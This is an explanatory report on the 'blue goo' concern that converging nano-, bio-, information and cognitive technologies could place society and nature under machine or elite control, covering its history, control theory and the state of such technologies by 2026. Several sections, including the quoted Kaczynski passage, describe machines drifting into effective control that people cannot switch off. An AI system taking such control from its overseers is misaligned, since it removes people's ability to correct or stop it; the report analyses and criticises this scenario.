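# The "blue goo" concern: converging technologies and machine control of society and nature

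## What is the "blue goo" concern, and where does the name come from?

The blue goo concern is the fear that converging technologies will put society and nature under the control of intelligent machines, or of a small elite that commands the machines. These technologies are nanotechnology (engineering with atoms and molecules, on a scale of billionths of a metre), biotechnology, computing and brain science, which engineers combine so that each extends what the others can do. The name comes from debates about nanotechnology around the year 2000, when writers labelled disaster scenarios by colour. In its older and more common meaning, which is nearly the opposite, blue goo is a force of microscopic police robots that would protect people from harmful ones.

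The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that campaigns on new technologies and corporate power, summed up the concern in one sentence of *The Big Down* (2003). It imagined "super machines" that evolve to manage complex human and environmental systems, and eventually either seize the world or come under the control of a "corporate elite that rules omnipotently".

That sentence contains two claims. The first is that machines will come to run society and nature themselves, and the second is that a few people will do so through machines. Both start with machines taking over the management of systems that people find too complicated to manage well. They differ over who gives the orders, so evidence for one can count against the other. For example, if a company can retrain its machines or shut them down whenever it likes, that is a reason to doubt that the machines rule, but it is also a reason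 to worry about the company's power if nobody outside the company can do the same.

### Controlling a system and influencing it

A complex system, such as an economy or a river basin, has many parts that act on one another, which makes its behaviour hard to predict from the parts. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave examples of what happens when people meddle with such systems. Doctors and farmers overused antibiotics, and bacteria became resistant. Campaigns to wipe out malarial mosquitoes with DDT produced mosquitoes that were resistant to it. Malaria parasites also became resistant to several drugs. Joy attributed such surprises to feedback among many parts, and thought they were most likely where human behaviour is one of the parts.

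The DDT campaigns also illustrate influence without control. The sprayers greatly changed the mosquito population, but they could not bring it to the state they wanted and keep it there. Controlling a system means being able to do both, even when something disturbs the system. This requires a control loop, in which the controller senses the system's state, models what will happen next, decides, acts, and senses again to check whether the action worked. A thermostat has a crude loop of this kind, whereas a finance minister who cuts a tax mostly has influence. Control also comes in degrees and often covers only part of a system. For example, a dam operator may control the reservoir's water level but only influence the fish.

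The concern also depends on who controls the machine. People can let a machine run a control loop and still set its target, overrule it and switch it off when they please, as they do with a thermostat. The concern begins when people lose those powers, or when only a few people have them.

### NBIC and BANG

The list of technologies comes from a workshop on "Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance", which the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce held in Washington on 3 and 4 December 2001. It was attended by 81 people from government, universities and industry. The four technologies were nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, or NBIC for short. The organisers argued for treating them together because they share a material basis. Genes, nerve cells and transistors all consist of atoms, so tools that work at the level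 of atoms should in principle work on all of them.

The workshop's report, more than 400 pages long, called for making the improvement of human performance a national research priority. It mostly promised benefits to individuals, such as better health, longer lives and better memories. Some proposals went further. Two participants wanted a "Socio-Tech", a predictive science of how societies behave, which would identify the causes of disruptive events early enough for a government to prevent them.

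The ETC Group's *The Strategy for Converging Technologies* (2003) called the same four fields BANG, after the basic unit each field works with (bits, atoms, neurons and genes). The group matched each unit with something that its users would control.

| Field in NBIC | Basic unit in BANG | What it would let people control, according to ETC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Atoms | Matter |
| Biotechnology | Genes | Life |
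| Information technology | Bits | Knowledge |
| Cognitive science | Neurons | Mind |

The first two columns are uncontroversial. In The Ecologist's *Future Perfect?*, Jim Spohrer, a chief technology officer at IBM and no critic of the programme, explains convergence as the power to manipulate bits, atoms, neurons and genes at once. The third column is much more contestable, and there the critics depart from the workshop. Being able to alter a gene is a long way from controlling life, for the reason the DDT campaigners discovered. But the column does capture the ambition and the order of the argument, in which the power to manipulate the small parts comes first and control of the large systems made from them is supposed to follow.

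Joy used another label, GNR (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics), and some writers preferred GRAIN, which adds artificial intelligence. NBIC has no letter for artificial intelligence. In 2003 the ETC Group placed it under cognitive science, as something that a better understanding of thought would make possible. The official term "converging technologies" was still in use in 2013, when the OECD reported that scientists and policymakers had been growing more interested in them since the start of the century, and that the early enthusiasm had often led to funding, above all for nanotechnology.

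### Gray, green and blue

The term "blue goo" came after "gray goo," which the engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that would build things atom by atom. These machines, which Drexler called assemblers, would be so small that making anything sizeable would take enormous numbers of them, and the obvious way to get that many was to have them copy themselves. Gray goo is the result if the copying never stops and the nanorobots consume the living world for raw material.

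Drexler's arithmetic made the idea famous. If an assembler and each of its copies take a thousand seconds to build another, their number doubles 36 times in ten hours, to a little over 68 billion. On Drexler's figures, their mass would reach a ton in less than a day and exceed the Earth's in less than two. The calculation assumes an unlimited supply of energy and of the right atoms in accessible form, and it doesn't address whether anyone could build the first assembler.

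Many chemists thought that nobody could build self-copying nanorobots. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that self-copying mechanical nanorobots were impossible, partly because atoms would stick to the "fingers" meant to place them. George Whitesides of Harvard pointed out that engineers did not know how to make a self-copying machine of any size. Drexler disputed the chemistry but later gave up much of the scenario. In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, Drexler proposed tiny factories that would not copy themselves. The ETC Group's *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004) reported that this reversed Drexler's earlier view that molecular manufacturing would need self-replication. Phoenix added that gray goo could come only from deliberate and difficult engineering, and that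 a flood of new weapons and an arms race were far more serious dangers. The worry had shifted from machines getting loose to people using them, which is much closer to the elite claim.

Green goo is a biological version of the same idea, described in the ETC Group's *Green Goo* (2003). The group questioned why anyone would build a self-reproducing machine when living things already reproduce. It expected industry to use bacteria, viruses and proteins as machines, or to build hybrids of living and non-living parts, and it feared that some of these would escape and multiply. Its evidence was the record of genetically modified crops. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture found 500,000 bushels of soybeans contaminated with stalks from maize that the company ProdiGene had engineered to produce a pig vaccine. The case shows that engineered organisms can escape, but not that they then spread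 without limit. Green goo also has a second meaning. Nanotechnology Now's online glossary, *Goos & Pastes*, defines it as a tool for limiting the human population, probably through infections that sterilise people but do no other harm.

The same glossary gives the older meaning of blue goo, the opposite of gray goo: beneficial technology, or "police" nanorobots that would hunt down harmful ones. Phoenix, who wrote the definition, credits the term to Alan Lovejoy, apparently in 1989. This defensive blue goo, as this report calls it, might replicate too much and would be hard to clean up.

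Phoenix also defined a "goo" as a mass of small machines that can copy itself, and a "paste" as one that can't. By that definition, the blue goo concern isn't about goo, because it doesn't depend on the machines copying themselves or even being small, and could apply to a data centre.

### Where the newer meaning came from

The box in *The Big Down* headed "Who will colour your world?" sets out three theories, each with a literary or commercial nickname. Gray goo is the sorcerer's apprentice and green goo is "Toys 'R Us". The "Blue/Gray Goo Theory" comes between them, subtitled "Brave New World", and contains the sentence about super machines and the corporate elite. No earlier first-hand use of the name in this sense has turned up, but that is not enough to credit the ETC Group, or anyone else, with coining it.

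The ETC Group does not seem to have been much attached to the name. On the page with the box, it also calls the danger a "Gray New World". In a newsletter dated January/February 2003, it reprinted the table almost word for word, but headed the middle column "Gray Governance Theory" and replaced Huxley's *Brave New World* with Orwell's *1984*. The change matters a little because Huxley's subjects are comfortable and conditioned to like their lives, while Orwell's are watched and afraid, although the sentence underneath fits either novel.

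The glossary at the back of *The Big Down* uses "blue goo" in the older sense, for armies of nanomachines proposed as a means of law enforcement, so both meanings appear in the same publication, some forty pages apart. By the summer of 2003, when Prince Charles's interest in nanotechnology had put gray goo on the front pages of British newspapers, the ETC Group's *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003) was presenting the argument as one between gray and green goo. "Blue goo" never became a standard term for machine rule, and readers who see it elsewhere can assume it means the law-enforcement nanomachines unless the context shows otherwise.

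Pat Mooney set out most of the idea's main elements before the label existed, in a long essay written in 1999 and 2000, when the group he worked for was still the Rural Advancement Foundation International. In *The ETC Century*, Mooney expected nanotechnology, robotics and the neurosciences to join genetic engineering and to control life politically as well as physically. The introduction casts a corporate elite as the villain, and Mooney called the world order that such firms would create the "Binano republic", a pun on "banana republic". The phrase was used in the press release when the essay came out in April 2001, under the title RAFI's *The "ETC" Century* (2001).

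Mooney was less interested in gray goo. The Taipei Times (2003) reported that Mooney was not particularly worried about tiny robots crowding out human life, and agreed with Mihail Roco, the head of the US nanotechnology programme, that nanotechnology was the next big thing. Roco called Mooney's group "nonscientific". That was a fair enough description of its staff, since Mooney had no research credentials in the field, but it is a weaker objection to the blue goo concern, which is mostly a claim about power.

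The concern about machine control also appears elsewhere without the name "blue goo". An entry in UIA's Encyclopedia of World Problems and Human Potential, *Displacement of human intelligence by machine intelligence*, warns of severe disruption if managing global society comes to depend on computers because only they can deal with its complexity.

### The passage that made the two claims famous

Both claims had already reached a large audience. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a hopeful book about people merging with computers, and quoted in it a few paragraphs headed "The New Luddite Challenge". He named their writer only on the next page. It was Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many more over 17 years. Joy, who had read part of the book before publication, began handing the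 passage to friends and watching their reactions as they turned the page. He reprinted it in *Wired* in April 2000.

The passage first assumes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can, so that no work needs human effort. It then considers two possibilities.

In the first branch, the machines make their own decisions. Kaczynski supposed that people would drift into dependence on machines, without deliberately handing over power or having machines seize it. As society grew more complex and machines more intelligent, people would let machines make more of the decisions because the results were better. In time, the decisions that keep the system running would become too complex for any human to make intelligently. At that point, Kaczynski wrote, "the machines will be in effective control". People could not just turn the machines off, because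 they would depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

In the second branch, a tiny elite controls the large systems, though the average man might still control his own car or personal computer. Kaczynski thought that this was already so and that only two things would change. Better techniques would give the elite more control over the masses, and the end of human labour would make the masses superfluous. A ruthless elite might exterminate them, and a humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would keep them fed and busy with hobbies, and treat those who complained. These people might be happy, but they would have the status of domestic animals.

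The first branch is the better argument. It doesn't require anyone to intend harm, and it doesn't really need the opening assumption either, since machines that were better only at running power grids, markets and supply chains could make people just as dependent. Its last step is weak, because people depend on many things they cannot switch off, such as electricity, and still decide how to run them. Kaczynski had to assume that nobody would keep the understanding or spare capacity needed to choose differently.

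The second branch depends much more on the assumption, because the masses become superfluous only if machines do all the work. It also treats the elite as a united group with the same attitudes, and it excludes a third outcome, in which many people share control of the large systems through elections, courts or rival institutions. Kaczynski dismissed that possibility in half a sentence, asserting that a tiny elite already controlled such systems.

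Joy had reason to dismiss the passage. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy thought he could easily be the next target. In the essay, Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. He also rejected any general hostility to technology, having spent 25 years building computer systems and believing that engineering had made life immeasurably better. But calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not refute the argument, and Joy admitted to seeing "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He took from it the idea that complex systems have unintended consequences, and that danger can build up through small advances that are each sensible by themselves. When Joy raised this with Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.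 Hillis meant to reassure him, but the answer is also a fair summary of the first branch of Kaczynski's argument.

Joy himself mainly feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups with only knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large, closely guarded programmes. The elite claim is instead about too few people holding power, so a remedy for one fear may worsen the other. If governments responded to Joy by confining the dangerous technologies to a few trusted laboratories, they would create the kind of concentration that alarmed Mooney.

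The sentence in *The Big Down* probably draws on Kaczynski's two alternatives, since the ETC Group cited Joy's writing on these technologies. The group described the elite as corporate and extended the machines' control to nature. Kaczynski wrote only of machines running human society, while the super machines described in 2003 also manage environmental systems.

*The Invisible Future*, a chapter that was an early reply to Joy, is relevant to both versions. It argues that Joy was perceptive about the future but viewed it too narrowly, leaving out how societies respond to a technology as it arrives. Joy had written that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", and the chapter replies that his not seeing any brakes did not mean there were none.

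## How would merging technologies make societies and ecosystems controllable?

The "super machines" of the blue goo concern could rule society and nature only if societies and ecosystems can be controlled at all. The organisers of the NBIC workshop of December 2001 expected converging technologies to bring much of this control, because everything consists of the same atoms. That argument is poor, and a better one starts from the control loop, which applies to a river or a market without requiring control of its molecules.

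### The argument from atoms

Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, both of the US National Science Foundation, edited the workshop's 2002 report and wrote its overview. They didn't set out a formal argument, but their reasoning starts from the material basis that the four fields share. Roughly, they reason that atoms make up molecules, molecules make up cells, cells make up bodies and brains, and people make up societies. In their view, anyone who understands how the parts at one level combine, and has tools to rearrange them, can therefore understand and alter the levels above.

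Roco and Bainbridge expected the same principles to give people control of small systems, such as neurons and computer components, and large ones, such as human metabolism and vehicles. They included society because they thought researchers could now use mathematics and computing to treat nature, human society and even scientific research as closely coupled, hierarchical systems. One participant described the division of labour in a short verse, in which cognitive scientists think of a thing, nanotechnologists build it, biologists implement it, and computing specialists monitor and control it.

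The editors expected people to merge with intelligent machines or be served by them, and gave little thought to people taking orders from them. They predicted robots and software agents that would work on principles compatible with human goals and personality, and fast connections between brains and machines that would transform factory work and "ensure military superiority". They also imagined humanity becoming something like a single interconnected brain.

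The argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises. A debt recorded in ink in a ledger can later be transferred to magnetic marks on a bank's disk. The atoms that record it are all different, but the debtor owes the same amount, because the debt depends on what people and courts recognise. Someone who could move every atom in the ledger could destroy the record, but could not learn from those atoms whether the debtor will pay.

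The European Commission asked 25 experts, with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as rapporteur, to consider converging technologies. Their July 2004 report, *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann 2004), made much the same objection. Bottom-up engineering assumes that a problem has a physical basis and that engineers can solve it at that level. But thought, meaning, emotional response and patterns of social life arguably come from growing up among other people. In the group's example, devices monitor every physical variable in a patient's body and find nothing wrong. If the illness has social causes, the clean bill of health may make the patient feel worse.

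The group also noticed that even the smallest parts may not be under control. Nanotechnologists hope to make new materials by letting matter organise itself. The group argued that to get something really new this way, researchers have to relax their control, and nobody knows the properties of the result beforehand. Those properties can be dangerous, and at least one reinsurance company had already questioned whether nanoparticles were insurable.

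Acting on small parts sometimes changes large systems, as when a vaccine that works on molecules ends an epidemic. But a health service counts cases across the population to learn that the epidemic is ending. Higher levels have regularities of their own. These weaken the argument from atoms, but they also make control easier. A thermostat regulates a room without tracking air molecules, and a life insurer can estimate next year's deaths without knowing who will die.

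### Socio-Tech

Socio-Tech, the workshop's most direct proposal for controlling a society, relied on regularities of this kind. Its proponents were the anthropologist Jessica Glicken Turnley and Gerold Yonas, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They wanted to combine data from the life, social and behavioural sciences to predict what people would do. Governments could then stop undesirable behaviour early and encourage behaviour that benefited society. The emphasis on prevention is probably due to the workshop's timing, less than three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

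Socio-Tech is a control loop applied to society. Data are used to monitor society, models predict what will happen, and the government acts on the predictions. Someone must decide what counts as "undesirable", and Socio-Tech has no scientific method for making that decision.

Predicting which rare individuals will do harm is also difficult. Suppose one person in 100,000 is planning an attack, and a model correctly classifies 99 per cent of attackers and 99 per cent of everyone else. In a country of ten million, it would flag 99 of the 100 attackers, along with about 100,000 people who had no such plan. If the police act on a warning and nothing happens, they can't easily tell whether they prevented an attack or the model was wrong, so its builders lose the evidence they need to improve it.

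Socio-Tech is more believable when applied to large groups than to individual suspects. In 2009 Alessandro Vespignani of Indiana University forecast that people would one day predict social events much as meteorologists predict hurricanes, according to *Technology on way to forecasting humanity's needs, Vespignani reports in Science*, a news item from CNetS, the university's network-research centre. Vespignani's examples included the economic effects of billions of new internet users in China and India, and the exact flights to cancel to halt a pandemic. The "wild card" was the social behaviour of large numbers of people, but Vespignani expected better data and more computing power to make it easier to define.

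### A river basin as a control loop

Nordmann's group defined converging technologies as those that enable one another in pursuit of a shared goal. Nanotechnology supplies probes and sensors, and biotechnology supplies methods for recognising particular molecules and cells. Computing turns more and more physical states into data and models them. The group also added the social sciences to the American list, and these study how people respond to incentives. Together with machinery to act on the results, these fields provide the parts of a control loop.

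An imaginary river basin can serve as an example. Its river rises in snowy mountains, passes a dam, waters some farms and flows through a salmon fishery to the sea. All the equipment in the example exists.

| Step | Dam | Farms | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Gauges and satellites measure flow and snow | Probes measure moisture in the soil | Biologists sample DNA that fish shed into the water |
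| Model | A computer simulates the coming inflow | A program estimates what the crops need | Biologists estimate the size of the stock |
| Decide | An operator, or a program, chooses how much to release | Farmers choose how much to draw, within a legal limit | An agency sets the season's catch |
| Act | Motors move the gates | Pumps and valves deliver the water | Fishers haul in or stay home, and inspectors check |

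At first these three loops are separate and interfere with one another. Now suppose the authorities connect them through one program. In a dry spring, the satellites detect little snow. The program calculates that by August the lower river will be too warm and shallow for salmon, so it holds back water in June and closes some of the farms' valves. In August, the motors open the gates. The gauges downstream show that less water has arrived than predicted, so the program increases the release. A person may still approve each step, but the loop can now run without one.

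Instruments can show whether the water reached the salmon, but not whether the salmon were worth the lost crops. Nordmann's group considered this the central political fact about converging technologies, which it thought always involve setting an agenda. One of its examples was a Norwegian researcher's proposal for "salmon-productive aquatic environments", which would combine salmon genomics, environmental science, systems theory and economics. The name makes salmon production the goal, and a farmer upstream might have chosen a different one.

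The group also described a feedback loop that would include people. A system for combating obesity would combine data on food products, shopping, individual health and diets, advise each person what to eat, and send information back to regulators and food producers. The group conceded that restaurants and food suppliers could use the same system for targeted advertising. Both uses need the same sensors and much the same model, but have different goals.

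Roco (2020), in *Principles of convergence in nature and society and their application*, listed ways to control a system without directing every part of it: changing the conditions at its boundary, controlling the rules by which its parts interact, controlling a few essential parts, and guiding the flow of information and energy. In the basin, an authority could cap the total amount of water that farms take, write the rules for trading water rights, run the largest dam, or decide which forecasts to publish. Roco had by then added artificial intelligence to the four NBIC fields and saw it increasingly used to observe complex systems.

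This is very different from rearranging atoms. Roco still believed that nature and society follow similar principles from the bottom up, but he distinguished reducing a system to its essential features from reducing it to its individual components. The paper's wider claims are less useful. It describes the same spiral pattern in tornadoes, galaxies and the development of smartphones, but this resemblance won't help anyone control any of them.

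Somebody also has to decide where the system ends. In *The Industrial Ecology of Emerging Technologies*, Braden Allenby (2009) used Phoenix, Arizona, to show that the right boundary depends on the purpose. A study of crime can stop at the city limits, because the police keep their statistics that way, but a study of water has to take in the whole Colorado River basin, American water law, the tourists who make golf courses popular in nearby Scottsdale, and local efforts to plant gardens that need little watering. If a program for controlling the water system leaves out the golf courses, their effects will still appear as unexplained disturbances.

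### Control without long-range prediction

A controller that keeps measuring a system can correct its mistakes, even when the system's future is unpredictable. Joy's examples of resistant bacteria and mosquitoes therefore don't quite show that nobody can control such a system.

Let x(t) be the distance of some quantity from its target in week t, and u(t) the correction that a controller makes that week. Suppose that

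x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t).

Without a correction, the gap widens by a fifth every week, so a gap of 100 units grows to about 619 in ten weeks (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.19). If the controller measures the gap each week and applies u(t) = −0.7·x(t), the equation becomes x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t), and the gap halves every week. After ten weeks, the 100 units have shrunk to about 0.1.

An error of one unit in the first measurement grows to about six units in a ten-week forecast and 38 in a twenty-week forecast. The controller doesn't rely on such forecasts. If its gauge always reads one unit too high, the system settles 1.4 units below the target. The controller doesn't need an accurate model either. If the gap would widen by 60 per cent a week without correction, instead of the assumed 20, the same rule still shrinks it, though only by a tenth each week.

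The controller needs recent measurements. If they are a week old, the system swings back and forth around the target before settling. If they are two weeks old, the same correction destabilises the system, and the swings grow by about 6 per cent a week. Fishery managers face this problem whenever they set this year's catch from last year's count.

Public institutions have longer delays. Battaglia, Mei and Dumas (2018), in *Systems of Global Governance in the Era of Human-Machine Convergence*, described an unavoidable "governance deficit". People can judge a rule only after it has been in effect for a while, and by then new technologies and habits have appeared that its writers couldn't foresee. Roco, writing about the governance of converging technologies, wanted corrections to be made about as quickly as disturbances occur. This is sound engineering, but when disturbances are fast, it is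 also a reason to let machines make the corrections.

The controller must also be strong enough. If a gap grows by a fifth each week and the controller can correct at most one unit a week, it can never recover from a gap of more than five units, because the gap grows faster than the controller can close it. Such a system could look well controlled for years and then move permanently beyond control after one large shock.

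Feedback control also depends on having a chance to correct errors, which is lost if the first error drives the salmon extinct. It is a poor guide to releasing a gene drive, an engineered gene that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of half, because the people who release it may be unable to take it back. In cases like these, a controller should intervene only if it can predict the effects well.

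The arithmetic shows that control can be possible even where long-range prediction isn't. But the example has only one variable, and a real basin has thousands, many of them linked, so this doesn't prove that anyone can control a basin.

### Ashby's law

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described the law of requisite variety, under which every controller, human or machine, is limited by the number of different responses it has available.

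Suppose that twelve kinds of disturbance, such as a flood, a heatwave or a broken pump, can strike the basin, and that its operators have three possible responses. Suppose also that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different results. Each result can then come from at most three disturbances, one for each response, so the twelve disturbances produce at least four different results, whatever responses the operators choose. To get the same result every time, they would need twelve responses. In general, the number of different results is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

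Ashby's law implies that complete control requires far more responses than modest control. If the operators can accept any of four results, three responses may be enough. If they want an exact river level, harvest and salmon run every year, they need a response for almost everything that could go wrong.

Allenby thought that Marxism in the Soviet Union and China collapsed because central planners couldn't manage the complexity of a modern industrial economy. Economies have since become more complex, and he doubted that anyone could control the global economy centrally, or would be able to picture it as a whole for much longer. This history is some evidence against a single controller, but it doesn't settle whether machines could do the job, since they can track far more than a planning office could. However, Soviet planners also relied on false figures from factory managers, which faster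 computers would not have corrected.

A controller can satisfy Ashby's law by adding responses, which better sensors, models and machinery allow, or by reducing the variety of the thing it controls. Allenby's history of the railways contains an example of the second, although Allenby used it for another purpose. Before the railways, London time was four minutes ahead of Reading and 14 minutes ahead of Bridgwater. In the United States, each railway company kept its own time, so Buffalo at one point had three different station clocks and Pittsburgh had six. Standard time made the networks easier to run by removing these differences.

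Standard time did little harm, but an authority could also simplify the river basin by straightening the channel, requiring every farm to plant the same crop and stocking the river with one strain of salmon. Allenby warned that engineered organisms may be less resilient than wild ones, which evolved along with their surroundings, because industry selects for throughput and economic value. A simplified basin might be easier to manage in ordinary years but collapse faster in a bad one. Simplifying a society means leaving people fewer choices, and a government or company could do that with quite crude technology.

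### People react

Allenby used the term reflexivity for the way information that people develop about a human system becomes part of that system and changes it. For example, people change their behaviour when they learn what somebody expects of them, whereas a forecast doesn't change a hurricane's course. Reflexivity is the core of what Allenby called wicked complexity, as distinct from the complexity that comes from having many parts, from parts interacting in new ways, or from operating on a planetary scale.

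The feedback example can include reflexivity. When the program closes the farms' valves, some farmers will pump groundwater instead, which may draw water away from the river. If the pumping undoes half of every correction, the gap shrinks by only 15 per cent a week. If it undoes more than five-sevenths, the gap starts growing again, although the program is issuing the same orders as before.

The program could start monitoring the wells. The farmers could then tamper with the meters, sue, or elect someone who promises to switch the program off. Each step adds variety, and unlike a drought, the farmers are trying to defeat the controller. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart made the related point that a statistical regularity tends to break down when a government uses it for control. This is a serious problem for Socio-Tech, because its predictions would rest on data from before anyone used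 those predictions to intervene.

But people's reactions can also help a controller. When people believe that a central bank will bring inflation back to 2 per cent, firms and unions set prices and wages accordingly, which helps the bank do so. People can therefore be controlled despite reflexivity, but control depends partly on what they know, want and are able to resist. A controller who can shape those things has a large advantage.

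The same applies to ecosystems, because people increasingly decide what lives in them. Allenby observed that conservationists save pandas and tigers partly for their charm, while many insects and plants die out unnoticed. A model of salmon therefore has to include the politics surrounding them. Battaglia and colleagues described the same relationship on a planetary scale, where human activity changes the Earth and those changes in turn affect society.

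### Surprises

The technologies used in the control loop will also disturb the system it is meant to control. Allenby thought it was probably impossible to predict the effects of a major technology before people adopt it. The railways helped create modern management, national financial markets and a new sense of time, and nobody could have predicted these from a complete description of a steam engine.

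Roco, the programme's leading advocate, had a similar worry. A few years after the workshop, he named possible instability in development as a main long-term concern about converging technologies. He thought the new tools might cause disturbances that people would struggle to control, and that some of these might affect the foundations of life. He also thought the resulting systems were complex and might behave in ways that their parts didn't suggest. This last reason is awkward for the argument from atoms, because it implies that people could control the parts and still be unable to control the whole. Roco proposed governance that would anticipate problems and adapt to them, which amounts to adding a second layer of control over the first.

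Surprises are less of a problem for feedback than for forecasting, because a controller can release more water when a river is low without identifying the cause. But it can respond only to what it measures. If it measures flow and temperature while a new farm chemical is killing the insects that young salmon eat, its readings will stay normal, and the first sign of trouble will be that the fish fail to return.

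### The argument that survives

The argument from atoms fails because it infers what controls a system from what the system is made of. The control-loop argument holds for particular quantities, such as a reservoir's level, the traffic on a road or the number of fish that boats may land. It is strongest where sensors measure the right thing often, corrections are quick and strong enough, mistakes are reversible, and the people affected can't or don't want to undo the corrections. Converging technologies can improve most of these conditions, and computing will often matter more than nanotechnology. Neither argument shows that anyone could hold a whole society or ecosystem in a chosen state, and Ashby's law and human resistance are good reasons to doubt it.

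That is only partly reassuring, because people can lose control of a system without anyone else gaining it. Nordmann's group gave the example of climate-controlled offices. The executives who commission such a building don't explicitly choose to give up opening a window or drawing a curtain, but they do so as a result of a different economic choice, and the occupants' complaints don't easily change the design. The group feared that people would surrender more and more freedom and responsibility to "a mechanical world that acts for them". It also thought that faith in a technological fix for everything could be dangerous even though no such fix exists. If a city hands control of its river to a program in the belief that it can manage the whole basin, its people may forget how to run the dam, even if the program never manages more than the water level.

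## How much do machines control now?

By late 2026, machines were running many control loops without a person approving each action. Most of these loops were narrow and fast, such as those that held a grid's frequency steady, cancelled a share order or sprayed a weed. People still made most of the broad, slow decisions, such as how much water a state may take from a river, though they often relied on computer forecasts. The technology had also developed differently from how the NBIC workshop planned.

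### The forecasts of 2002

The workshop's editors, Roco and Bainbridge, listed what converging technologies might achieve within 10 to 20 years. In *Convergence Research for Universal Processes*, Roco (2024) reviewed about thirty of these visions and judged that most "are in development now or have become reality". This is a generous standard, since a project can stay in development indefinitely, and Roco had led the programme. Some visions did come true, such as personal advisers, which Roco links to smartphones and AI systems. The visions that matter more for control, which involve materials, brains, genes, laboratories and farms, have had very uneven results.

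The editors expected materials with exactly the properties engineers wanted, and machines built up from the nanoscale. Part of this has happened. Fatty nanoparticles carry the RNA in some Covid vaccines, and chipmakers produce transistors with parts a few nanometres thick. But manufacturers make these things in bulk, and nobody has the kind of factory Drexler imagined, which would place atoms one by one.

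*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives a good idea of how far the atom-by-atom approach has got. The team, at the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies, reversed the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope, in which a sharp tip moves over a flat surface. Molecules standing on a surface served as the tips, and the team built on a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule held a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap. The researchers removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to leave a reactive spot, took off the iodine cap, and brought chip and molecule together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking an image after each step. When they pulled the two apart, the carbon pair usually stayed on the chip. They then repeated the process with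 a fresh molecule.

The researchers worked at four degrees above absolute zero. Depending on the step, between 84 and 97 per cent of attempts succeeded, and the largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. This weakens Smalley's objection that atoms would stick to the "fingers" placing them, at least for this one reaction. The technique is still very far from factory production. If each placement works 93 per cent of the time and nobody repairs mistakes, a nine-pair pattern comes out right about half the time (0.93⁹ ≈ 0.52) and a hundred-pair pattern about once in 1,400 tries. Drexler's self-copying assembler would have contained roughly a billion atoms. According to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic newsletter article, Drexler never denied that molecular manufacturing would also need many different reactions, specialised tools, error correction and automation.

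Brain-machine connections have advanced further, though mostly as medicine, and no factory or army depends on brain implants. Several people with implants from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, can now move a cursor about as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse, sending 8 to 10 bits of information a second. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which draws on the company's own publications. This is a large gain for people who cannot move their arms, but it is far slower than the "broadband" links the editors had forecast. A home broadband line carries tens of millions of bits a second.

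Few people have a brain-computer implant. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That month, the US Food and Drug Administration let it begin a pivotal trial, the late stage of testing that can support an application to sell a device (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). China had already become the first country to approve such an implant for sale. That device, made by Neuracle in Shanghai, sits on the brain's outer membrane and drives a robotic glove (Scientific American, *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*). Only adults aged 18 to 60 with partial paralysis from a neck injury can have it (Isaacs-Thomas, 2026, *In a First, China Approves Brain Implant for Commercial Use*).

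In all these devices the person commands the machine, but a machine can also send signals to the brain. In February 2025 US regulators approved a Medtronic system for Parkinson's disease that reads a patient's brain activity and adjusts its own electrical stimulation, within limits that a doctor sets. This is a control loop that runs automatically inside a human brain, but it controls tremor and stiffness, which does not resemble the control over "Mind" in the ETC Group's table.

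The forecast about genes looks much better. Roco and Bainbridge expected researchers to gain control over the genetics of people, animals and crops, and they suggested that genetics might borrow methods from the computer processing of human language. The second idea may be their best guess. Ozkan's *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (2026) explains that Evo 1 and Evo 2, two models used at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in California, work much like chatbots but predict the next stretch of a genetic sequence. Brian Hie's team used them to write complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The team made 285 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026).

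That is about one success in 18, with a very small genome. The natural phage they started from has about 5,400 genetic letters, while the bacterium it infects has more than four million. According to Semafor's *AI writes entire microbial genome* (2026), the researchers used Evo 2 to write most of a microbe's genome but did not build the microbe, which probably would not have lived. Proteins are easier to design than genomes. In *De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins*, Vázquez Torres and colleagues (2025) used a generative model to design small proteins that saved mice from lethal doses of toxin.

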